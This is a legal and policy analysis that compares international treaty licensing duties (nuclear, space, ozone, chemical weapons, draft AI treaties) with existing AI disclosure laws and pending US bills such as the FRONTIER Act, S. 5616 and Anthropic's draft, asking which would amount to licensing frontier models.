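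The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the general rules for keeping such promises. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 26, states must perform their treaties in good faith. Under Article 27, they cannot use their own law as an excuse for failing to do so, so if Congress voted down a licensing bill after ratification, the United States would still be in breach. Under Article 31, a treaty's terms have their ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, unless the parties intended a special meaning. Later practice also counts if it establishes that the parties agree on an interpretation.

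Much depends on whether a treaty prescribes a result or a method. If a treaty required states to keep lead in drinking water below a certain level, a state could replace its pipes or treat the water, and would fail only if the water did. If the treaty required states to replace lead pipes, a state that left them in the ground would be in breach however clean its water was. (Lawyers also use "obligation of means" for a duty merely to make a serious effort, which is a different idea.)

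A treaty duty to license would prescribe a method, so a government without a licensing system would be in breach as soon as the deadline passed, even if every developer in the country behaved perfectly. Disclosure laws would satisfy the duty only if it were worded loosely enough to cover them. A duty to prevent AI catastrophes, by contrast, would prescribe only a result. A government could choose disclosure laws to achieve it, and it would be hard to prove that choice wrong until a catastrophe had happened.

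### Reactors: a license in so many words

The preamble to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) reaffirms that responsibility rests with the state that has jurisdiction over a nuclear installation, so the treaty leaves licensing to national authorities. Article 7 obliges each state to have a licensing system and to provide for "the prohibition of the operation of a nuclear installation without a licence". States must also inspect installations and enforce license terms, including by suspending, modifying or revoking licenses. Article 8 requires a regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff.

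Article 2 defines a license as an authorization that the regulator grants to an applicant. New York's filing rule for AI developers would not meet this definition because the state office grants nothing, sets no terms and has nothing to revoke. A treaty drafter who wanted to exclude mere filings could reuse most of the definition.

The express prohibition covers operation, so if drafters only replaced "nuclear installation" with "frontier model", they would prohibit unlicensed operation without expressly prohibiting unlicensed training. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide, *SSG-12 Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, a license generally covers a particular stage of an installation's lifetime. A reactor is far less dangerous before anyone starts it up, but a frontier model can be dangerous as soon as training ends, because someone could steal it.

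The nuclear convention is also weak evidence that a treaty can make a reluctant government set up a licensing system. When negotiators adopted the convention, the United States had licensed reactors for four decades, and most other countries with nuclear power had regulators too. The convention has no penalties, and states report on their own performance and question one another about the reports at review meetings.

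### Spacecraft: authorization with a gap in it

Article VI of the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty* is looser. It provides that private activities in space "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty doesn't define authorization, mention a license or give grounds for refusal, and it creates no body to check whether states comply.

A 1986 UK law makes it an offense to carry out space activities without a license. The United States has never had a single general license for space activities. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launch and reentry, the Federal Communications Commission licenses radio communications, and the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce licenses private remote sensing. Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026) lists activities that may not fall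 directly within any agency's mandate, including satellite servicing, orbital computing, commercial space stations and work on the Moon.

For example, the FCC licensed Earendil-1, a satellite designed to reflect sunlight toward Earth. The agency could decide whether the satellite might transmit, but it stated that concerns about the satellite's purpose were outside its jurisdiction.

American officials have known about the gap for years, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) traces the attempts to close it. A 2015 law required the Obama administration to submit a plan, and the administration chose the Department of Transportation. Congressional Republicans preferred Commerce, and their bill almost passed in 2018. The Biden administration sent Congress a different proposal in 2023, just before a House committee was due to consider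 a rival bill, and the effort stalled again.

President Trump then ordered Commerce to propose individual authorizations for activities that Article VI covers. The order, quoted in the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* (2026), describes them as "not clearly or straightforwardly governed by existing regulatory frameworks". Commerce responded with a certificate that companies may apply for if they wish. Officials must normally decide within 120 days, with up to 60 more to resolve disputes between agencies. Holland & Knight (2026) list four grounds for denial:

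- The applicant is unlikely to keep its commitments, or can't.
- The mission would probably harm national security.
- It would probably put the United States in breach of its international obligations or damage foreign relations.
- It would probably pose an unacceptable danger to space operations, assets or the public.

These grounds are substantive, and the proposal also contemplates revocation. But a company that doesn't apply breaks no law, so the scheme fails the first condition of the four-part test. The Office of Space Commerce chose four participants for a pilot in November 2026, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page. Under its *Call For Interest*, a certificate granted in the pilot will on its own have "no direct legal effect". Morgan Lewis reports that the office's director, Taylor Jordan, acknowledged to a House panel in July that fully filling the gap may require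 statutory authority his office doesn't have.

This may put the United States in breach. Jah, a space scientist, interprets Article VI to mean that no entity will operate in space without authorization. Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, argues that American agencies can't use Article VI as a reason to block a company. On her blog, Ground Based Space Matters, she adds that the article isn't self-executing, meaning it has no force in domestic law until Congress legislates. Both could be right, because Jah's reading concerns what the United States owes other countries, while Montgomery's concerns what agencies may do to Americans. In that case, American agencies would have no power to prevent a breach of the treaty, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, the United States couldn't use that as a defense.

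No state appears to have taken the United States to court over Article VI in the treaty's nearly sixty years, which could reassure a government with an AI disclosure law. But American officials themselves treat the uncovered activities as a problem to solve, so this history doesn't establish that "authorization" can mean doing nothing.

### Ozone and nerve agents: permission under a cap

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Smuggling became a serious problem in the 1990s, so in 1997 the parties added Article 4B, which requires each of them to "establish and implement a system for licensing" imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. The deadline was January 2000 or three months after the article took effect for the country concerned, whichever came later. Parties also had to report to the treaty's secretariat within three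 months of introducing the system, and the secretariat circulates a list of those that have reported.

Article 4B doesn't give the grounds on which officials must refuse a shipment. Most of those grounds come from limits elsewhere in the protocol, since a country that has used up its quota has to turn importers away. American regulations apply the limits through allowances, which a company uses up as it imports new supplies. Nobody needs to judge whether a particular tank of refrigerant is safe. An AI treaty that divided up a fixed amount of computing power could work the same way, but officials would have to count operations rather than assess models.

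The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to individual approval. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and VX. The convention bans them except for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and caps each state's total holdings at one metric ton. Most production must take place at a single small facility that the state has approved. Other facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine with the state's approval. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year don't need approval.

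Under US Commerce Department regulations, a company that plans to make more than 100 grams a year must declare its facility in advance. The department considers facilities that submit their annual declarations approved unless it notifies them otherwise within 30 days. This is the best precedent for a government that wants to treat a filing as an approval. It doesn't quite fit New York, because Commerce can object during those 30 days, while DIGIT, New York's AI office, has no equivalent power if it receives a complete statement.

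International inspectors visit Schedule 1 facilities, so other governments can learn whether a state's approvals have any effect in practice. The Outer Space Treaty has no similar inspections, which probably helps explain why the American gap has lasted so long. If an AI treaty also lacked inspectors, governments could expect few challenges to their own reading of a vague duty.

### What the AI drafts would require of national law

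Draft AI treaties combine bans, licenses and audits, which each need different laws. A ban needs a law that makes the banned activity an offense and some way of detecting violations, but no application procedure. A license needs an authority that can approve or refuse applications. An audit produces information, and it can stop an activity only if the people who receive that information have the power to stop it.

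The earliest of three detailed drafts is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023). It would ban developing, possessing or using any AI system above 10^24 operations, for civilian or military purposes, and would require governments to make even possession a crime, or at least unlawful. Between 10^21 and 10^24 operations, developers and users "must show that they are following appropriate regulations and safeguards", such as information security, risk assessment, predictions of dangerous capabilities and third-party auditing.

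The draft doesn't specify to whom a developer must show this, when, or what happens if the evidence is poor. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework covering much the same subjects, so the state could argue that a developer shows its safeguards by publishing one. But the draft calls for "appropriate" safeguards, and SB 53 sets no minimum. The clause would in effect require a license if officials had to judge whether safeguards were appropriate before training began, but the draft doesn't say whether they must. It also measures computation in 32-bit operations, although developers now do most training in 16-bit or smaller formats. Read literally, that would leave most of their computation uncounted.

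Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies on audits. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, then examine models above it during development, at intervals the institutes approved. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make sure its development paused. Private auditors would check developers' security and management.

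Developers could start training under this treaty without permission, so it provides for a suspension power rather than a license. One sentence is closer to a licensing standard, though, since it says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. The review section of the same paper quotes the UK's institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. National legislators would therefore have to decide whether officials should read "convinced" strictly, which might force them to pause nearly everything, or wait until they can demonstrate an unacceptable risk, which might mean pausing almost nothing.

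The EU has the most to build on, since the Commission can already evaluate a model and restrict it. But the AI Act excludes research before release, so it is doubtful that the Commission could order a pause during training. The American state laws would fall well short of this treaty because no official can order a pause at any stage.

The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 operations. For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10^23. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, says that runs above 10^22 "require monitoring",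 which undersells the agreement. Article IV makes these runs subject to a license:

1. Before a run starts, the government reports it to an international technical body, with all the code and data and an estimate of the computation.
2. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
3. Both must approve the run in writing. Either may refuse or require changes.
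4. The technical body monitors the run and can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities.

This requirement meets all four conditions of the test, but a national licensing office couldn't satisfy the requirement. France would have to make it unlawful for a French company to train a model that American or Chinese inspectors hadn't approved, even if French officials were happy with it. Each country would also need a domestic agency to enforce limits on AI research. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for restricting private industry to keep a treaty promise: the 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol.

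An earlier, more lenient version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, counted 30 days of silence from an international agency as approval, although the agency could extend the period as often as it liked. The later agreement requires written approval, so a developer can no longer gain approval because an official is slow.

| Draft | Banned | Needs permission | Audited or monitored |
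|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI (2023) | Development, possession and use above 10^24 operations | Unclear; developers above 10^21 must "show" safeguards | Third-party audits are one possible safeguard |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Nothing in advance | Nothing | Models above a threshold to be set, with a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| MIRI agreement (2025) | Training above 10^24, or 10^23 for existing models | Training above 10^22 | The same training runs |

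Other proposals for licensing training are simpler. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Robert Trager and others, under which companies would need a license to train above a suggested threshold of 10^24 operations. Cloud providers could refuse to serve anyone without a license. An international organization would certify countries rather than models, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A government with a weak law could therefore lose export markets, a stronger incentive than any in the space or nuclear treaties.

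However "license" is defined, the disclosure laws' thresholds don't match the treaties'. The American state laws start at 10^26 operations, 100 times the point at which the 2023 draft and the MIRI agreement ban training. Every new model that SB 53 covers would therefore be illegal under those treaties. A run of 5 × 10^22 operations would need two inspectors' approval under the MIRI agreement but triggers no duty under any of the American laws. The EU's extra duties begin at 10^25, although its basic documentation rules apply from roughly 10^23 under the Commission's guidelines.

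MIRI's researchers call their numbers best guesses, and numbers are easy to amend. Negotiators might well choose a threshold closer to those in existing laws, so the comparison below assumes that they do.

### Testing existing rules against three clauses

A treaty on frontier AI could use any of these clauses:

- **Authorize and supervise.** "The development of frontier models by companies shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the state." This follows the Outer Space Treaty.
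- **Prohibit without a license.** "Each state shall establish a system of licensing for the development of frontier models and prohibit their development without a license." This follows the nuclear convention, with "development" in place of "operation".
- **Prohibit above a limit.** "Each state shall prohibit training above a stated number of operations." The 2023 draft and the MIRI agreement both contain a version of this.

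| Existing rule | Authorize and supervise | Prohibit without a license | Prohibit above a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No; some supervision | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Arguable, but probably not | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Arguable for release; doubtful for training | No | No |
| US export order of June 2026 | No | No; it licensed foreign access only | No |
| China's filing system | Yes for public launch; no for training | Nearly, for public launch; no for training | No |

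None of the five laws sets a maximum size for a model, so all of them fail the clause in the last column. SB 53 and the EU Act use compute thresholds to decide which duties apply, and a developer that accepts those duties can train a model of any size. Even a licensing law would fail this clause if it let officials approve training runs above the limit.

The middle column depends on whether an official can refuse. California requires no official decision before a developer acts. New York's rule is worded like a licensing requirement, since a large developer may not develop a model without a current statement on file. The state could compare that statement to an automatic import license, which officials must always grant. The comparison would fail if the treaty defined a license as the nuclear convention does. Even without a definition, reading the treaty to allow licenses that officials cannot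 refuse would fit poorly with its purpose of preventing dangerous development. In the EU, a developer that hears nothing from the Commission may go ahead.

The export order did require a license, but only for foreigners' access to two models from one company, and it lasted less than three weeks. A single letter that was later withdrawn isn't "a system of licensing." Chinese officials do refuse approval to public chatbots, but the published rules don't plainly prohibit launching one before approval. China would have to rely on its practice or, more safely, amend the rules, and neither option would cover training.

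A disclosure law has a serious chance of meeting only the loosest clause, and New York has the best case of the American states. The state could cite the EU's "general authorisation" for telecoms firms, in which the law itself gives permission, and argue that it too authorizes developers on the condition that they file. It also continues to supervise them through incident reports, quarterly risk summaries and a renewal every two years. If the United States can be bound by Article VI while no agency authorizes some activities, the argument goes, a state that at least requires a filing must be doing enough.

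This argument is respectable but probably fails. The clause requires authorization *by the state*, which a company can hardly obtain by completing its own paperwork. European telecoms law also lets regulators bar a firm after serious or repeated breaches, a power DIGIT lacks. American practice in space adds little support, because practice affects a treaty's meaning only if it establishes agreement among the parties. The United States has also spent a decade trying to fill the gap in its own rules, and Greenberg Traurig's *Department of Commerce Proposes Space Commerce Certification Process* treats the absence of a unified regime as the problem the new certificate addresses.

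A treaty also normally binds a country throughout its territory, so the United States couldn't rely on a New York law that doesn't cover models trained and used outside the state. A federal version of the law would solve this problem but not the others.

California's case is weaker because its law doesn't even make filing a precondition. The state receives information about risks and incidents, which is a kind of supervision, but nothing in the law amounts to authorization.

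The EU could make the telecoms argument more convincingly, because the concept is its own and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. If a treaty covered only releases, the EU might persuade other governments that permission by law, backed by a power to stop a release, amounts to authorization and supervision. If the treaty also covered training, the EU would have to explain how the Commission supervises work that the Act largely excludes. China would meet the clause for public launches with little dispute, but its system would not cover a laboratory that trained a model for its own use.

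### What an approval system could reuse

A government that had to license development could still keep much of its disclosure law. The documents would be the easiest part to adapt, since a framework, a risk assessment and the EU's Model Report already contain much of what an applicant would have to submit. The main change would be timing. Developers now finish some of these documents on the day of release or later, but an official would need a version before training, when the developer knows less about the model.

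New York's rule that a developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" without a current statement could stay almost unchanged. Legislators would add that the statement takes effect only if the office approves it, and would set grounds for refusal and a deadline. Or they could use Commerce's method for dangerous chemicals and let a statement take effect after 30 days unless the office objects.

Companies must already notify the European Commission, often before training a model, and that notice could begin a license application if the law made them wait for approval. License examiners could use the Commission's power to inspect weights, source code and servers. Officials could use Illinois's yearly audits to check whether a licensed developer was meeting its conditions, and incident reports could give them a reason to reopen a license. China could contribute its experience in testing models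 at scale, though the tests would need different questions.

These laws help much less with detection. They depend largely on developers coming forward, which works tolerably for famous companies that intend to sell their models, but a company that expected a refusal would have a reason to hide. Without some way of tracking computing power, a licensing office in Albany or Sacramento would know only about the training runs that developers chose to mention. All three AI drafts therefore include such tracking. Miotti and Wasil would have governments report where large concentrations of advanced hardware are. Scholefield and colleagues would make cloud providers report how much computing their customers use. The MIRI agreement would give governments 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a monitored facility.

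## US bills that would let officials stop or approve a model

Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law in early December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Several proposals would give a federal official some power to stop a frontier model. They differ mainly in whether the official needs a judge's agreement and whether a developer has to wait for an answer before acting. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce it.

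### Asking a judge to halt a model

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill among members of Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), large developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finding an "imminent enumerated risk".

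The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Under that description, the government couldn't block a model for giving expert help with a nerve agent. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

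A good argument for involving a judge is that the judge would have made Commerce explain its June letter to Anthropic before it took effect. A federal judge can also act quickly, granting a temporary restraining order within hours and, if necessary, before hearing from the other side. Proof is the harder problem, because Commerce would have to convince a generalist judge that a disaster was foreseeable and near, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

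Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill. He also thinks it arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The June episode gives him some support. Commerce took two models off the market with a letter, and under the draft it would apparently have had to go to court, at least if it was trying to avert one of the listed risks. Anthropic received that letter and has an obvious interest in preventing Commerce from using others like it. But a court might have ruled out such letters anyway, given the legal doubts about this one.

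### An order from the Secretary of Commerce

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. The draft would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and imposed a three-year freeze on state laws on how AI is built, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The sponsors split it up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena explained in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte introduced the part on catastrophic risk on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national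 rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Section 8 of the U.S. House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary does not need a judge's approval first. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but can overrule that official.

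The strength of this power depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, and an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that covers a present risk of a distant disaster. A model on sale today that could foreseeably help someone release a pathogen in two years arguably poses such a risk. A developer would reply that "imminent" must add something, and that section 8 is headed "Emergency orders". The developer seems more likely to win, but the literal reading would turn an emergency power into something like general supervision.

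An order comes in two stages. Suppose the Secretary serves one on March 1.

1. This first order is provisional and needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard beforehand. The Secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too close, but must give the reasons in writing.
2. The developer has until March 11 to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, so by April 10 at the latest.
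3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on April 15, or seven days after the Secretary's decision if that is sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, in this case until July 14 at the latest.

The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on the current facts. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so a suspension could in principle last for years. Apart from renewals, delay by the Secretary helps the developer, whereas under a licensing system it would keep the model off the market. If the Secretary hasn't decided the hearing application by April 15, the provisional order expires, no final order can replace it, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order for a similar restriction without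 materially different facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Both rules would have helped Anthropic in June. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, also decides the outcome. If Commerce has published relevant testing methods, the Secretary must apply them before making the full finding, but the department doesn't have to publish any.

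No court may review a provisional order until a final order has followed it, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose a product for up to 45 days on one official's preliminary view, and if the Secretary then let the order lapse, the company could never challenge it under ordinary administrative law. Legion's lawsuit over the June letter ended similarly, with the restriction gone before any judge had ruled. A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court must hear the case quickly, but it can set the order aside only if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

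An order can restrict a model without shutting it down completely. The Secretary can limit particular users, uses or channels of access, or make the restriction depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. Each order must state what would end it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. Developers don't need permission unless their model is under an order. For that model, the system works much like a license, because the developer needs an official's permission to go ahead and the official can set conditions.

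The penalties are much heavier than in the state laws. Each violation of an order can cost $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so ignoring a final order for its full 90 days could cost $900 million. Willful violators risk up to ten years in prison. A company couldn't avoid the order by renaming the model, and unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order also covers fine-tuned or merged versions and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs.

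Section 8 also applies earlier than the EU's powers, which mostly concern models on the market. The Secretary could stop a training run or the internal use of an unreleased model, such as one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack. The power covers every company that has started a qualifying training run, whatever its revenue. But it would be hard to use at the very start of a run. With no model to test, the Secretary would need other evidence of imminent danger, such as poor security at the data center or alarming behavior in an earlier model of the same series.

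The FRONTIER Act also has an exclusivity rule, under which Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Hashim's complaint about Anthropic's draft therefore partly applies to this bill, although the bill would give Commerce a fast power of its own in exchange. Commerce could perhaps still send a letter like the one in June if it relied on a different danger, such as use by a foreign military's intelligence service. Officials would then have more freedom to use other laws against a danger they called less urgent than against an imminent catastrophic one.

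### Licensed assessors and unlicensed models

The license the bill would create is for assessors. "Very large" frontier developers would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor of the kind California's SB 813 provides for. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

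Anyone acting as an IVO would need a license from the Under Secretary. Before granting one, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if, for example, the IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The scheme meets all four conditions of the test, with the assessor as the license holder.

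Unlike Illinois's auditors, IVOs would have a substantive standard for judging developers. They would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An IVO could therefore conclude that a company's framework was itself too weak.

But a developer can keep selling a model after a bad assessment, even if the IVO finds its response inadequate. The IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the IVO says it isn't, the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original assessment.

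Developers face penalties for denying the IVO access, missing a report or misleading the government, but the bill doesn't clearly require them to carry out the recommendations. Its rulemaking section mentions "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase is in a list of rules about IVOs, so it probably concerns corrective action by the IVOs.

If an IVO determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order under section 8 but may decline to issue one. The Secretary may also act without a referral, which matters because smaller developers have no IVO. If one of them had a dangerous model, the warning would have to come from the developer's own incident reports, a member of the public or the intelligence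 agencies.

This leaves a wide gap between a bad report and an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix known weaknesses early.

The bill also repeats New York's filing rule. Under section 4(k), a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's, and the rule would apply nationwide. But the statement has much the same contents as New York's and no official approves it, so the rule is still a registration requirement.

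### What would happen to state approval rules

Section 9 of the July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. The Great American AI Act draft would have displaced state laws for three years, but section 9 has no expiry date.

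The area of outside auditing includes any requirement that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of training or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. The July bill would therefore probably have stopped New York from turning its filing rule into a license, without creating a federal license to replace it. A state could argue that the clause covers only outside assessments and leaves approval to the states, but that reading is strained because an official who approves a model has to assess it.

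Trahan changed her position on November 19, when she released a summary of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She hadn't released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The same outlet's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state license for training would be an easy case, since it would plainly be stricter than anything in the July bill.

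*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. It cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. In September, the July bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a November hearing.

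California could use the room the revised version would leave. On November 18, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order a model shut down immediately in an emergency and cap the use of recursive self-improvement. They would also require independent safety testing throughout training and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The shutdown power would be a state version of section 8. The testing could become a license if developers had to stop and wait for the results, but it would be closer to an audit if training could continue.

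The July bill would probably have blocked the testing requirement, which is a form of auditing by outsiders. It is less clear whether the bill would have blocked the shutdown power, because a shutdown order isn't a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The exclusivity rule in section 8 wouldn't have protected a developer from such an order, since the rule binds only federal officials.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day as Trahan's summary. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as broad and bipartisan. Whether it would create a license will depend on its operative wording, which could turn a promise of government review into a mandatory approval, a veto or a report that nobody has to act on.

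### A veto before release

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on December 19, 2024. It expired with that Congress two weeks later. The bill would have let an official examine a model and forbid its release, and it is easy to mistake for a licensing bill.

S. 5616 would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an Under Secretary confirmed by the Senate. The office would have designed a test of whether a model increased the risk from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats, compared with what a person could do without such a model. Anyone seeking to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to run the test, send in the results and notify the office.

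The Under Secretary could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit the release if the developer hadn't sufficiently reduced those risks. The developer would get an explanation and could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model would carry up to ten years in prison.

Section 9 forbids releasing a model only if it "has been prohibited from deployment", so releasing a model that nobody has reviewed is lawful. The Under Secretary "may" open a review but doesn't have to, and the bill doesn't require the developer to wait for the result. A company could release a model the day after submitting its test results, and if it had published the weights, a later prohibition would come too late.

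Regulations might have fixed this, because the bill let the Secretary set timelines for the notification duty. A rule requiring notice 90 days before release would have created a waiting period and made the scheme resemble EU merger control. But a future Secretary could have required a week's notice instead, or set no period at all.

The Under Secretary's power to prohibit a model was also limited in time. A prohibition had to follow a review begun after the developer's notice, and the developer had to be told within five days of the review's end. If researchers discovered a dangerous ability six months after release, the office had no evident way to review the model again. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, since its Secretary can act at any time but has no scheduled review of a model before release.

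The definition of a covered model is also a problem, because it requires the model to be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this excludes unreleased models, so the rules on what to do before release would never apply. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the review pointless, but a new version of the bill should correct the definition.

S. 5616 would have let developers train a model without official permission, but they would have had to follow federal standards for adversarial testing and cybersecurity during training. The bill would have helped officials detect large training runs by requiring owners of data centers above a certain capacity to report the centers' locations. A center of that size running at its theoretical maximum could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Chip sellers and cloud providers would also have had to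 check the identity of foreign customers.

### A duty to take part in testing

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, which could include code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model commercially without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

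This bill is worded more like a license than S. 5616, because releasing a model without complying would be unlawful from the start. But a developer complies by cooperating with the tests, and the bill sets no minimum score, so a developer that handed over everything could release a model that had done terribly. The department would report its findings and recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, which could then decide whether to add a power to refuse release.

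The bill is therefore a much more demanding version of New York's filing rule. New York requires a developer to disclose who owns it, and the Department of Energy would require the model itself, but neither could reject a developer that had supplied everything. Like S. 5616, the bill regulates release but not training. It hasn't passed, and it will lapse in January along with the FRONTIER Act.

### A waiting period for building the next model

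In a blog post on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made proposals that went well beyond his company's October draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent testing with government authority to block models deemed unsafe. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

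A mandatory wait combined with a power to block could amount to a license. If a company had to wait while officials examined its model, and they could refuse on safety grounds, the first three conditions of the test would be met for that use, even if silence counted as approval. But a fixed delay with no decision at the end would only hold every company up by the same amount. Amodei called his proposal an early outline, and only statutory text would settle which of these he means. The risk assessments before training raise the same issue, because a developer that assessed its own risks and then went ahead would be doing what the disclosure laws already call for.

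### Which bill would amount to licensing

| Proposal | Unlawful to act without permission? | Individual decision beforehand? | Refusal on substantive grounds? | Power to stop the model later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | No | No | A judge may block a model at Commerce's request | Yes, through a judge |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | Only in form | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Only once there is an order | No | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
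| S. 5616 | Only once there is a prohibition | Only if the office opens a review | Yes, for five kinds of threat | Not after the review ends |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Only without taking part in testing | No | No | Only for failing to take part |

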